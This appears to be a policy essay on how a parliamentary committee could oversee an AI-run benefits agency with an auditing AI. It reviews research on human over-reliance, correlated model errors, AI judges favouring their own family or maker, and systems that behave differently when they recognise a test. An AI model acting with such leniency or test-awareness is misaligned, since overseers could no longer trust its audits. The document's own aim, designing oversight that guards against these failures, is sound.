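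The committee could therefore set flagged files to open at the relevant documents, such as two entries for the same savings account, without a sentence saying that the agency made a mistake. This helps only if the auditing AI selects the documents fairly. If it showed only those that count against a refusal, it would be giving its verdict indirectly.

The benefit of seeing evidence didn't last. By a later round, the accuracy of people from the same pool working without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% across all the sentences. On the doubtful sentences, seeing evidence no longer made a measurable difference, and seeing the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence score, reduced accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. Practised raters could probably find good evidence for themselves, so the AI's searches added little, but its wrong verdicts could still mislead them. A committee that tests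 its screens on new recruits should test them again once the same people have a year's experience.

### When people have to change their minds

The debate experiments of May and July 2026 used AI models as judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate with human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, and analysed 507 of their judgements. Each person chose between two statements on a scientific or technical subject, read or took part in an exchange with AI systems, and then chose again. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it paid for exploratory research into them and gave up.

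In the main debate condition, two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements. Of the 92 people who read these debates, 38 had the right answer beforehand (41.3%) and 53 had it afterwards (57.6%). Nineteen people switched to the right answer and four switched away from it.

Another 80 people questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for whichever statement the researchers had assigned to it, true or false. Their accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after), but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. An auditing AI should be right more often than an adviser with an assigned position, but staff who hear only its side of a case may also become more confident without becoming more accurate.

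Combining several people's judgements worked better. In their analysis, Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three and gave more weight to the more confident members' votes. The members never met, but the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. When other participants discussed a debate together for three to ten minutes, the discussion added nothing to what they had gained from reading it. The committee would probably do well to collect each person's verdict before anyone talks about the file.

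Results for weaker AI judges were mixed. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Some of these models could probably have answered many of the questions correctly without the debate, so it had less room to help, and all of them are well behind the best models of late 2026. Still, a cheap AI judge may not benefit from a debate as the committee's staff might.

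The human results have limits too. With 92 people, the figure of 57.6% has a margin of error of about plus or minus ten percentage points, so it is not clearly better than chance. The evidence that people improved is stronger than the evidence that they ended up judging well. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves, without having experts in each topic check them, and every question had two options, one of them right. Few people have strong feelings about the topics used. In contrast, a claims file may have several things wrong with it or nothing, and staff may hold firm views about people who claim benefits.

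### Looking for confirmation

More time and access to outside sources might reduce over-reliance. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people both. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, the freelancers read an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, then spent about twenty minutes researching the question online.

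After their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. This happened even in a second wave, where they earned an extra $15 for nearly every right answer. On average they scored about 74%, while GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so they could have done as well by copying it. Recchia and colleagues suggest that whenever people confirmed one of the AI's claims, they also became more confident in its conclusion. A committee staff member could make the same mistake by confirming the claimant's savings, the legal limit and the date of the letter, and then approving a refusal that is wrong because of how two rules combine.

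Ten other people answered the questions without AI help. They averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more, and the best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Ten people are too few to prove anything, and GPT-4 is now an old model. But if AI advice moves both good and bad judges towards the AI's own accuracy, the committee could lose its best readers' judgement while its average score stays the same.

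In a separate experiment with 192 people, seeing arguments for both answers improved accuracy when the AI was wrong, but not overall. A flag, however, already reveals the auditing AI's judgment to the committee's staff. To hide this, the committee could mix unflagged files in with the flagged ones and have staff record a verdict on each before learning which were flagged.

### Overseers who no longer do the work

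Jain and colleagues showed that people get better at checking with practice. The worry that they get worse without it is older. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating an industrial plant still leaves operators to step in when something goes wrong, but removes the daily work that kept them able to do it. The committee could at first recruit the benefits agency's former caseworkers, but if AI agents decide the claims for ten years, it will have to hire people who have never decided one.

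Better AI agents may make this worse. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents. They argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people grow complacent and failures are harder to notice. They add that an organisation may keep someone in place who can be blamed for a failure they had no real means of preventing.

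Working conditions also affect whether people judge for themselves. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring, and that productivity targets can reward them for accepting AI outputs quickly. Staff who are expected to finish ten files a day, for example, may sign all ten without reviewing them properly.

None of these works measured how fast a benefits auditor would lose skill, but guarding against that loss would take fairly little staff time. If each of the twenty staff spent one day a month deciding ten claims from scratch, without the auditing AI, they would decide 2,400 claims a year and use about 5% of their working time. The committee would also learn whether the staff could still decide claims without the AI.

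### Building distrust into oversight

The legal scholar Johann Laux, one of Gaube's co-authors, proposes designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or badly motivated. The idea comes from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that people can trust a democracy because its institutions are built on distrust. Regular elections, for example, protect voters who have trusted the wrong politician. Laux applies the same reasoning to the people who check AI systems, because a law that requires human oversight gives false comfort if the overseers do their job badly.

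Laux derives six principles from this. An institution should justify its use of AI and of human overseers, ideally with test results showing that the overseers can do the job. Auditors should rotate so they don't come to depend on the body they audit. Several people should decide together, and no oversight body should have unlimited powers. People harmed by a decision should be able to appeal it, and the public should know how the oversight works, including whether the overseers use AI.

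The principles address bad motives more than incompetence, and Laux acknowledges that they can conflict. Rotating auditors makes it harder for an agency to win them over, but it also removes them just as they learn to recognize an odd file. Group decisions can correct individual mistakes or amplify them. In a hiring example from Gaube and colleagues, naming two overseers risked spreading responsibility too thinly between them. Independent votes, as in Carro and colleagues' analysis, should reduce readers' influence on one another, but they take time. Having three people read each of the roughly 7,500 flagged files would use about half of the committee's reading capacity.

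### How often do staff overrule the tool?

The first of Laux's principles calls for evidence that the overseers are competent, and the committee could get it by testing its own staff. Gaube and colleagues describe appropriate reliance as intervening when an AI system is wrong and trusting it when it is right. The committee therefore needs to measure how often staff overrule the tool when it is wrong and how often they overrule it when it is right. Staff who approve everything the tool recommends would score 0% on both measures, and staff who toss a coin would score about 50% on both, so staff show judgement only if they overrule the tool more often when it is wrong than when it is right.

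People can have high overall accuracy without judging for themselves. Suppose the auditing AI flags 7,545 refusals, of which 45 are wrongful. Overruling the AI here means dismissing a flag.

| What the staff do | Mistaken flags dismissed | Correct flags dismissed | Files judged correctly | Wrongful refusals found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every flag | 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 45 |
| Dismiss every flag | 100% | 100% | 99.4% | 0 |
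| Read the files with care | 99% | 20% | 98.9% | 36 |

Because so many flags are false alarms, the staff who dismiss them all have the highest accuracy, but they miss every real problem the tool flags. The committee therefore has to worry about staff who ignore the tool as well as staff who obey it.

The figures can also be used to work out when overruling does more good than harm. Let w be the share of cases in which the tool is wrong, h the share of its wrong answers that staff overrule, and f the share of its right answers that they overrule. Staff correct a share wh of all cases and spoil a share (1 − w)f. In a hypothetical test on sample refusal letters, the tool is wrong about 10% of them, and staff overrule 60% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. Out of every 100 letters, they correct 6 and spoil 4.5. If a better tool is wrong about only 5%, the same staff correct 3 and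 spoil 4.75, so the tool would make fewer errors without them. The committee need not remove the staff, because they still catch most of the tool's mistakes. It could instead have a second person read each letter on which staff and the tool disagree.

To calculate either figure, the committee needs cases whose right answers it already knows, such as planted cases, parliament's rulings on sample letters, and refusals that claimants have overturned on appeal. It also needs enough cases in which the tool is wrong. With fifty such cases, a result of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

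Some staff should judge the same cases without the tool. If they catch 80% of the mistakes and colleagues who see the tool's verdict catch only 60%, the tool is making the committee's judgement worse.

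## What if the auditor's AI shares its faults or its maker with the institution's AI?

The committee can test whether its staff add anything to the auditing AI's work, but it also needs to know whether the auditing AI catches mistakes that the agency's AI agents miss. If the auditor and the agents run on the same model, the auditor may see nothing wrong with a wrongful refusal because it would have made the same mistake.

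An audit can fail even if everyone involved is honest, because similar AI systems tend to go wrong on the same cases. It can also fail because the company that supplies the auditing AI wants a particular result, even if its system is able to find the truth. These problems need different remedies, because a supplier with no stake in the result may sell a model that misses the same errors as the institution's, and a supplier with a very different model may be hoping for a contract from the institution.

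### What a second auditor adds

Suppose the committee buys two auditing AIs, each of which misses 10% of violations. Either one alone would miss five of the fifty wrongful refusals a year. If their errors are independent, the second also misses 10% of what the first missed, so together they miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, or one wrongful refusal every two years.

Errors are correlated when two systems tend to make them on the same cases. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are independent, and 1 means that both systems miss exactly the same cases. If each misses a share p of violations and the correlation is ρ, the share that both miss is

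p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

At a correlation of 0.5, this gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%.

| Correlation | Violations both systems miss | Of the fifty refusals, missed by both | Extra refusals the second system finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 2.75 | 2.25 |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 4.1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 10.0% | 5 | 0 |

A second auditor is still worth having at a correlation of 0.5, but a committee that assumed independence would underestimate the number of missed problems by a factor of more than five.

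Correlated errors do more damage when the agency's AI shares them with the auditing AI. Suppose each would misjudge 1% of claims, again with a correlation of 0.5. When the agency's AI is wrong, the auditing AI is wrong too with probability 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 50.5%. It would therefore approve about half of the agency's mistakes, even though it judges 99% of all claims correctly. A test on randomly chosen claims would not reveal this, so the committee should also test the auditing AI on mistakes the agency's AI has made.

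### Measuring overlap in mistakes

Researchers have only recently begun to measure how large the correlation is for real AI models. Good models agree whenever both are right, so counting how often they agree is not enough. Two independent models that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly will agree on 82% of them by chance (81% where both are right and 1% where both are wrong). An older measure, error consistency, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the two models agree on 91% of the questions, the result is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. For equally accurate models, this equals the correlation in the table. In this example, both models are wrong on 5.5% of the questions.

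In February 2025, Goel, Strüber and colleagues refined the measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their version counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer.

They then had nine AI judges, working without an answer key, mark 39 models' answers to difficult exam questions. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for the models' real accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model but only 67% of those from a large Llama model, although the Llama model had scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

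In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The tests used multiple-choice questions and the models are now old, but the trend complicates oversight because buyers want the most capable auditor they can get.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, June 2025) reports a similar result from more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even across companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, so a committee that bought both would have got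 nearly the same mistakes from each. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

Kim and colleagues also explain how a judge can be too generous without favouritism. It marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given that answer itself. For the same reason, it marks a better model's right answer as wrong when it would have got the question wrong. In an audit, mistakes that the agency's AI and the auditor's AI share would mostly stay hidden, because staff open the files that the auditor's AI flags.

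### The models of 2026

Newer measurements suggest that 0.5 is a realistic figure for the best models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the researchers' measure, the three models provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones. Choosing leading models from different companies barely helped, since their errors were about as correlated as those among Google's models.

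Some of this overlap may come from the answer key, because when the key is wrong, all the judges that answer correctly are marked wrong together. If judges have an apparent error rate of 8%, a key that is wrong 2% of the time could account for a quarter of those errors. A benefits audit would also involve different questions, so the committee would need to measure the correlation between the judges' errors on its own files.

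Hossain and colleagues found much less overlap between the leading models and five small open models, whose weights anyone can download. The average correlation was 0.07, although the small models were right only 66% of the time. If two auditors have miss rates p and q and their misses have correlation ρ, the share of violations that both miss is pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)). A strong auditor that misses 10% and a weak one that misses 34%, with a correlation of 0.07, would both miss about 4.4% of violations. Two strong auditors that each miss 10%, with a correlation of 0.56, would both miss 6.0%, so the weak partner would be the better choice.

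But the weak partner also raises false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 34% of the sound refusals, it would send about 51,000 files a year to staff who can read only 44,000. Raising the threshold for a flag would reduce the number of files but make the system miss more unsound refusals. Simple voting between the two kinds of model did not reliably help either. In the 400-pair test, the three leading models reached 93.3% accuracy by majority vote, while a mixed panel of eleven reached 91.5%. On a second set of questions, the mixed panel did better.

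Adding many more systems does not necessarily remove shared blind spots. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 suppliers. All 67 failed on seventeen of the problems (5.2%), while a statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. The size of that gap is uncertain because seventeen is a small count. The formula for two auditors is exact, but with three or more, the correlations between pairs don't determine how often all of them fail together.

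People may be more useful as a second check than their accuracy suggests, because they make different mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that errors in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. These are errors in stated probabilities, so the figures can't be used directly in the formula for missed violations. But they are a reason for staff to read some refusals that no AI has flagged.

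### Favouring a relative, or its maker

AI judges also tend to favour their own model family for reasons other than shared mistakes. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared how much support different judges gave the same answers, so answer quality could not explain the result. In four families of older open models, judges gave their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges did. Familiarity may be the reason, since the judges found text from their own family easier to predict. Adjusting for this reduced the measured effect by 61%, although that does not prove that familiarity causes it.

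Removing the supplier's name from the traces before the audit would probably help little. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every AI judge of medical answers ranked its own answers higher than outside judges ranked them. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced this bias by only about 8%.

A model may also be lenient towards the company that made it. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven AI companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI treated their own maker's controversies more favourably than other models did. Finke and Casper found no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google, and they leave open whether any company intended the effect. xAI's models scored 0.15 on a scale where 1 would mean total loyalty to the maker and total hostility to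 its rivals.

Not every model shows this pattern. On a question about the future of AI, *Value Leakage* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 did not favour OpenAI and that Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. Discussing the news is also very different from checking benefit refusals. But if one company had built both the agency's AI and the auditing AI, every serious finding would reflect badly on that company. Even slight leniency could affect verdicts on borderline refusals, and no single verdict would reveal it. Finke and Casper needed thousands of answers to detect the effect. The committee could run a similar test by giving the auditor identical files under different suppliers' names and comparing the verdicts.

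A supplier that wants the agency's next contract could influence the result without a disloyal model, by slightly raising the threshold for a flag and calling this a way to save staff time.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors with an interest in the result comes from pollution control. Since 1996, certain industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative over two years (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

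The experiment covered 473 plants, and the researchers randomly placed about half of them under new rules. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central pool. Independent engineering colleges then rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the rechecks earned more.

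Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, an air pollutant, but 59% of the rechecks were over it. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than the usual cost of taking and analysing the samples, so some auditors probably measured nothing.

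The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly under the new ones, so they evidently knew how to audit honestly but had reasons not to under the old rules.

The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, and a few very dirty plants account for part of the average fall. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect. Gujarat adopted the reform in 2015 and now uses software to assign auditors at random, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research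 centre that worked on the experiment.

Parliament could adopt most of this for the benefits agency. It could pay for the auditing AI from its own budget, draw the supplier at random from an approved list and tie part of the fee to rechecks. It should also be suspicious of any bid below the cost of the computing power needed to read every trace in full. But rechecking 20% of the 150,000 refusals would take up about two thirds of the staff's reading time, so the committee would probably settle for a smaller sample.

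These rules would do little about shared faults. Choosing randomly between two suppliers would not help if their models miss the same cases. In Gujarat, the colleges used the same technology and procedures as the auditors, so both could have missed a fault in the method. That was acceptable when the problem was dishonesty, but in an AI audit, the people who recheck refusals should work without the auditing AI.

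### Different suppliers, public ownership and outside audit

A rule that the agency and its auditor must use different suppliers would at least prevent a company from auditing its own product. The committee would have to pay for a second contract and for connecting another system to the agency's records. It would also need a set of known violations to test whether the rule reduces shared faults. If there are 200 violations and each system misses 10% of them, about two should get past both systems if their errors are independent and about eleven if the correlation is 0.5, which is a large enough difference to notice. But the test may understate how many blind spots the systems share, as any test on known cases may.

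Different overseers could also use different models. Kim and colleagues simulated twenty employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each employer used a randomly selected AI model, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants were presumably weak, but if the agency, the ombudsman and the court all used models with the same blind spot, a claimant would face a similar risk of being turned down by all three.

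Public ownership would remove the supplier's commercial interest. The auditing AI should belong to parliament or the audit office, because if a ministry owned it, the government would control its own auditor. Training a leading model would cost far more than most parliaments could justify, so running a copy of an open model is more realistic. The company that made the model could not withdraw or alter that copy. The committee would still need its own engineers and computers, and would have to check the model for faults and loyalties that its maker had left in it.

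If the committee buys from a private supplier, it could ask outsiders to inspect the company. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal led by the auditing organisation AVERI, would give auditors secure access to information that companies do not publish, such as training processes, internal records and the model's inner workings. It describes four levels of assurance:

| Level | What the auditors rely on | Rough cost |
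|---|---|---|
| 1 | Largely what the company tells them | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Mainly their own evidence, gathered over months, assuming no active deception | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Full access and continuous monitoring over several years | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Checks meant to expose even determined cheating | Several million dollars a year |

The proposal describes the cost estimates as very uncertain and the top two levels as out of reach for now. Level 2 would still help the committee, because at that level the auditors confirm that the model they examined is the one in use. The framework covers safety and security rather than similarity between models, so Parliament would have to ask separately whether the supplier had trained its model on the output of the agency's model or given it instructions about the agency.

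Outside auditors can also lack independence. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that only a few hundred people work full time on this kind of assessment, and many AI experts own shares in AI companies. It recommends that lead auditors hold no direct stake in the company they audit. It also calls for research into funding auditors through insurers, regulators or an industry levy, and cites Gujarat as one of the few places with evidence on such schemes.

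### Too few suppliers, and suppliers that leave

One objection to all these remedies is that few companies can build a capable auditor. If only three could, and one of them supplied the agency's AI, the committee would have two to choose from. Picking one of them at random would offer little protection, particularly if both hoped to replace the third as the agency's supplier.

The objection is strongest for violations that only a leading model could recognise. But much of the audit is narrow enough for an older or smaller model. Results from Hossain and colleagues suggest that the best available model isn't necessarily the best second auditor. Parliament could set a maximum joint miss rate on known violations instead of requiring a place near the top of a general ranking, which would let more companies compete.

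The committee also has to prepare for losing its supplier. If the company went bankrupt, or cancelled the contract during a dispute with the government, the staff would be back to reading 4.4% of the claims. If the supplier could cancel at will, the committee's influence would depend on the supplier's goodwill, contrary to Pettit's condition that influence be unconditioned. A long notice period and a right to keep running the current version would help. A second system that already audits a sample of files could take over faster than a newly bought one, though the committee would have to pay for it even in years when nothing went wrong.

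Suppliers are more likely to change a model than to withdraw it. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that an audit's conclusions should lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, and that each certificate should name the version and configuration it covers. It acknowledges that companies update AI systems often, that behaviour may change subtly, and that there is no agreement on how large a change should require a new audit. The committee could keep using the old version until the new one passes a test on its 200 known violations.

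The committee would also need to be told about changes at the agency. If the agency switched to the model that the committee's auditor uses, the auditor would start missing many more of the agency's mistakes, even though nobody had changed the auditor.

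## What can people check without trusting any AI?

The auditing AI's reports would not reveal such a change, because they omit any mistake the AI misses. To notice it, the committee needs evidence that people can gather without relying on an AI model.

### Redoing a random sample by hand

Suppose the twenty staff draw 3,000 files at random from the ones the auditing AI has cleared. They decide each claim again without AI help and find no mistakes. This takes three weeks if each person does ten files a day.

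If one cleared file in a thousand were wrong, the chance of drawing 3,000 files without an error would be 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. The staff can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.1%. The shortcut for this calculation is the rule of three, which puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 3/n after n checks without an error.

An error rate just under 0.1% would still mean nearly 1,000 wrong decisions in a million. The limit also holds only if the staff recognise every mistake they see. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to 0.2%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, applies the rule of three to trials in which no patient suffers a side effect, and tells readers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for side effects.

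A sample of this size can easily miss rare mistakes. If the auditing AI cleared all fifty wrongful refusals, there would be an 86% chance that none of them was among the 3,000 files. The staff would have to read about 58,000 of the million files to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, which is more than they can read in a year. If they sampled only from the 150,000 refusals, they would need to read about 8,700 files, which would take nine weeks.

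Checking a sample of files can also miss mistakes concentrated in a small group. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the rule of three also works for subgroups, such as patients of a certain age. If only 60 of the 3,000 files came from people with a foreign pension, finding no mistakes among them would show only that the error rate for that group was below about 5%. With the same effort, the staff could check 300 files from each of ten groups, and finding no mistakes in a group would show that its error rate was below about 1%. But they would have to guess in advance which groups the agency was treating badly.

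### Planting violations

People can check a sample of cleared files to estimate how many mistakes remain. They can also plant violations and measure what share the auditing AI catches. Rahman's contract uses secret tests to make a monitor do the work, rather than to measure how well the work is done.

Suppose the staff plant 200 refusal letters that give no answerable reason, and the auditing AI reports 180 of them. Its detection rate in the test is 90%, but another 200 letters might have given a slightly different result. A standard way to allow for this is the Wilson interval:

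(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of planted cases, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.9 and n = 200, the true rate lies between about 85% and 93%.

If staff have confirmed 800 real letters without an answerable reason, this range implies that the auditing AI passed another 60 to 140.

The range applies only to violations like the planted ones, not to kinds nobody has imagined. An auditing AI that is good at spotting empty reasons may be bad at noticing a savings account counted twice. If the staff divided their 200 cases evenly among ten kinds of violation and the AI caught 18 of the 20 cases of one kind, its detection rate for that kind could be anywhere from 70% to 97%.

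A system may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Officials can take a voting machine aside on election day and cast test votes on it. But the cryptographer Ronald Rivest objected in *On the notion of ‘software independence’ in voting systems* (2008) that somebody could signal to malicious code whether it was running a test or a real election. The code would then count votes correctly during the test and falsify the count afterwards. Tidy paperwork in the invented files could similarly reveal a test to an auditing AI. Staff can make the test harder to recognise by changing one fact in a copy of a real file instead of inventing a claimant.

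When staff redo decisions by hand, they draw their sample after the auditing AI has given its verdicts. The AI therefore can't behave better on the sampled files unless it can predict which ones they will draw.

Neither method tests the rule itself. For example, a rule might count money that a mother holds for her disabled child as her own savings. Staff who decide her claim again under that rule will refuse it again, so they will record no error. The auditing AI will also do well on planted cases, because staff will have planted violations of the rule, not objections to it.

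### Election audits as a working model

Well before anyone proposed auditing AI, election officials had to deal with software they could not fully check. *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems* (Rivest and Wack, 2006) proposed a principle for choosing voting machines. A voting system is software-independent if an unnoticed change or error in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome of an election. The software may still have faults, but people must have some way to discover a wrong result without examining the code.

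Rivest tests for software dependence by imagining an adversary who can secretly replace all the software in the system. If she could rig an election without fear of detection, the system is software-dependent. A touchscreen machine that stores votes only in its memory fails this test, while a scanner that reads paper ballots passes because people can count the paper. Rivest's approach is to verify the election results rather than the voting system.

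Rivest also doubted that having two systems from different vendors record the same votes would remove the dependence on software. The same doubt applies to relying only on different suppliers for the agency and its auditor. Two systems that check each other are safer than one, but people still have nothing else to compare their results with.

Paper ballots let people check a machine's count only if someone reads them. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) explains how to do this check without reading every ballot. In one version, a comparison audit, officials draw a ballot at random, read it themselves, and compare their reading with the machine's reading of the same ballot. They repeat this until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough. If it never is, they count every ballot by hand, and that count replaces the machine's result.

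The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit stops before a full count when the reported winner actually lost. For a risk limit of 10%, Lindeman and Stark give a simple formula. The audit can stop after n ballots if

n ≥ (4.8 + 1.4 × (o₁ + 5o₂ − 0.6u₁ − 4.4u₂)) / m

The margin m is the winner's lead in votes divided by the number of ballots cast. o₁ and o₂ are the numbers of sampled ballots on which the machine overstated the lead by one vote and by two, and u₁ and u₂ are the numbers on which it understated the lead by one vote and by two.

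In their example, 10,000 people vote, the winner gets 4,000 votes and the runner-up gets 3,500. The margin is 500 / 10,000 = 0.05. If the machine read every sampled ballot correctly, officials can stop after 4.8 / 0.05 = 96 ballots. If it counted one sampled vote for the runner-up as a vote for the winner, it overstated the lead by two votes, so officials need to check (4.8 + 1.4 × 5) / 0.05 = 236 ballots.

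The number of ballots cast affects the sample size only by changing the percentage margin, so an election with ten million ballots and the same percentage margin would also need a sample of 96. Stark later calculated that about 70 ballots could confirm a statewide contest in California at a risk limit of 5%, if the reported results were accurate. For a close race with a margin of 0.2%, the formula gives 2,400 ballots even if every reading matches.

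A 2011 audit in Merced County, California, shows how people can use software without trusting it. The county's voting system could not report how it had read each ballot, so officials scanned all 7,120 ballots and a doctoral student wrote a program to read the images. They published the program's readings before drawing a sample to check by hand, so that nobody could change the readings afterwards. Each of the four people present then contributed two digits to a number that determined which ballots to draw, so no one person could choose them. All 198 hand readings matched the program's, which confirmed the official winners at a risk limit of 10% without anyone having to trust the student's program or the county's.

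The committee could treat its auditing AI like the student's program. The AI would read every file and publish fingerprints of its verdicts before committee members from rival parties rolled dice to choose the sample.

But a few misread ballots don't matter if the winner's lead is large, whereas every misread benefits claim matters to the person who made it. Checking a small sample of claims can only show how often the agency as a whole makes mistakes. If people checked 300 randomly chosen refusals and found no mistakes, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all refusals were wrong, but anyone wrongly refused would still need to appeal.

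The fallback is also much more expensive. If a sample of refusals failed, the twenty staff would need over three years to decide all 150,000 again. Parliament would have to set aside money for extra caseworkers beforehand, because otherwise the committee would be reluctant to fail the sample.

### What could replace the paper ballot?

A paper ballot is good evidence because the voter marks it, software cannot alter it, and other people can read it later. A benefits agency has no single record like that, but several records together come fairly close.

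| Record | Who holds it besides the agency | What staff can check with it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claimant's own letters and forms | The claimant, if she kept copies | Whether the agency lost or misread a fact | Whether she left something out |
| The refusal letter | The claimant | Whether the agency's trace contains the letter it really sent | Whether the stated reason is true |
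| Bank records | The bank and the claimant | Her savings on a given day, and whether a payment arrived | Whether she has accounts elsewhere |

Banks also run on software, some of which may be AI, but the agency does not control that software, and customers have good reason to notice when a balance is wrong.

Lindeman and Stark prefer ballots that voters mark themselves to records that a voting machine prints, because voters may not look at the printout. The same difference will matter if people apply for benefits by chatting with an AI agent that fills in the form. If the agent misunderstands a claimant and she approves the form without reading it, staff who check the decision against the form will not find the mistake, so the agency should also keep her original words.

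Some people leave no file. Rivest gives the example of an electronic list of voters with no paper record of who signed in. Even if officials have every paper ballot, they cannot check that the number of ballots matches the number of people who voted. Likewise, if the agency's chat agent wrongly tells people that they don't qualify and they give up, no sample of claims will include them. The committee would have to look for them elsewhere, perhaps through welfare advisers or a household survey.

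Gathering outside records also takes time and cooperation. Staff might write to 3,000 claimants and hear from only 2,000. Those who are ill or have lost their homes may be less likely to reply and more likely to have been wronged by the agency, so if staff ignored the missing 1,000, they could report an error rate that was much too low. Lindeman and Stark warn that an election audit "might be mere theater" without convincing evidence that the ballots are intact. The committee should similarly report how many records it failed to get. It would also need a legal right to see bank records, with limits to protect claimants' privacy.

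People also have to agree on how to read the evidence. A risk-limiting audit relies on each ballot having a correct interpretation under rules that officials set beforehand. Parliament's rulings on sample letters would give the staff similar rules for judging refusals, but the staff would probably disagree more often than people counting votes, because most ballots are easy to read.

### Proofs that a small program can check

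In mathematics, people can sometimes accept the work of a far more capable system without trusting it, by asking for a formal proof. Every step in a formal proof follows from earlier steps by fixed rules of logic, so a program can check each step without information about how the AI found the proof. Hales (2026) notes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years. In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

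The Fermat proof and many other recent proofs are written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small trusted program in Lean, the kernel, has to accept each proof. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026) announced the release of a large set of results from an unreleased model, with Lean code for many of them. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, reports that there were 722 papers and that about 45% came with Lean code. OpenAI soon withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

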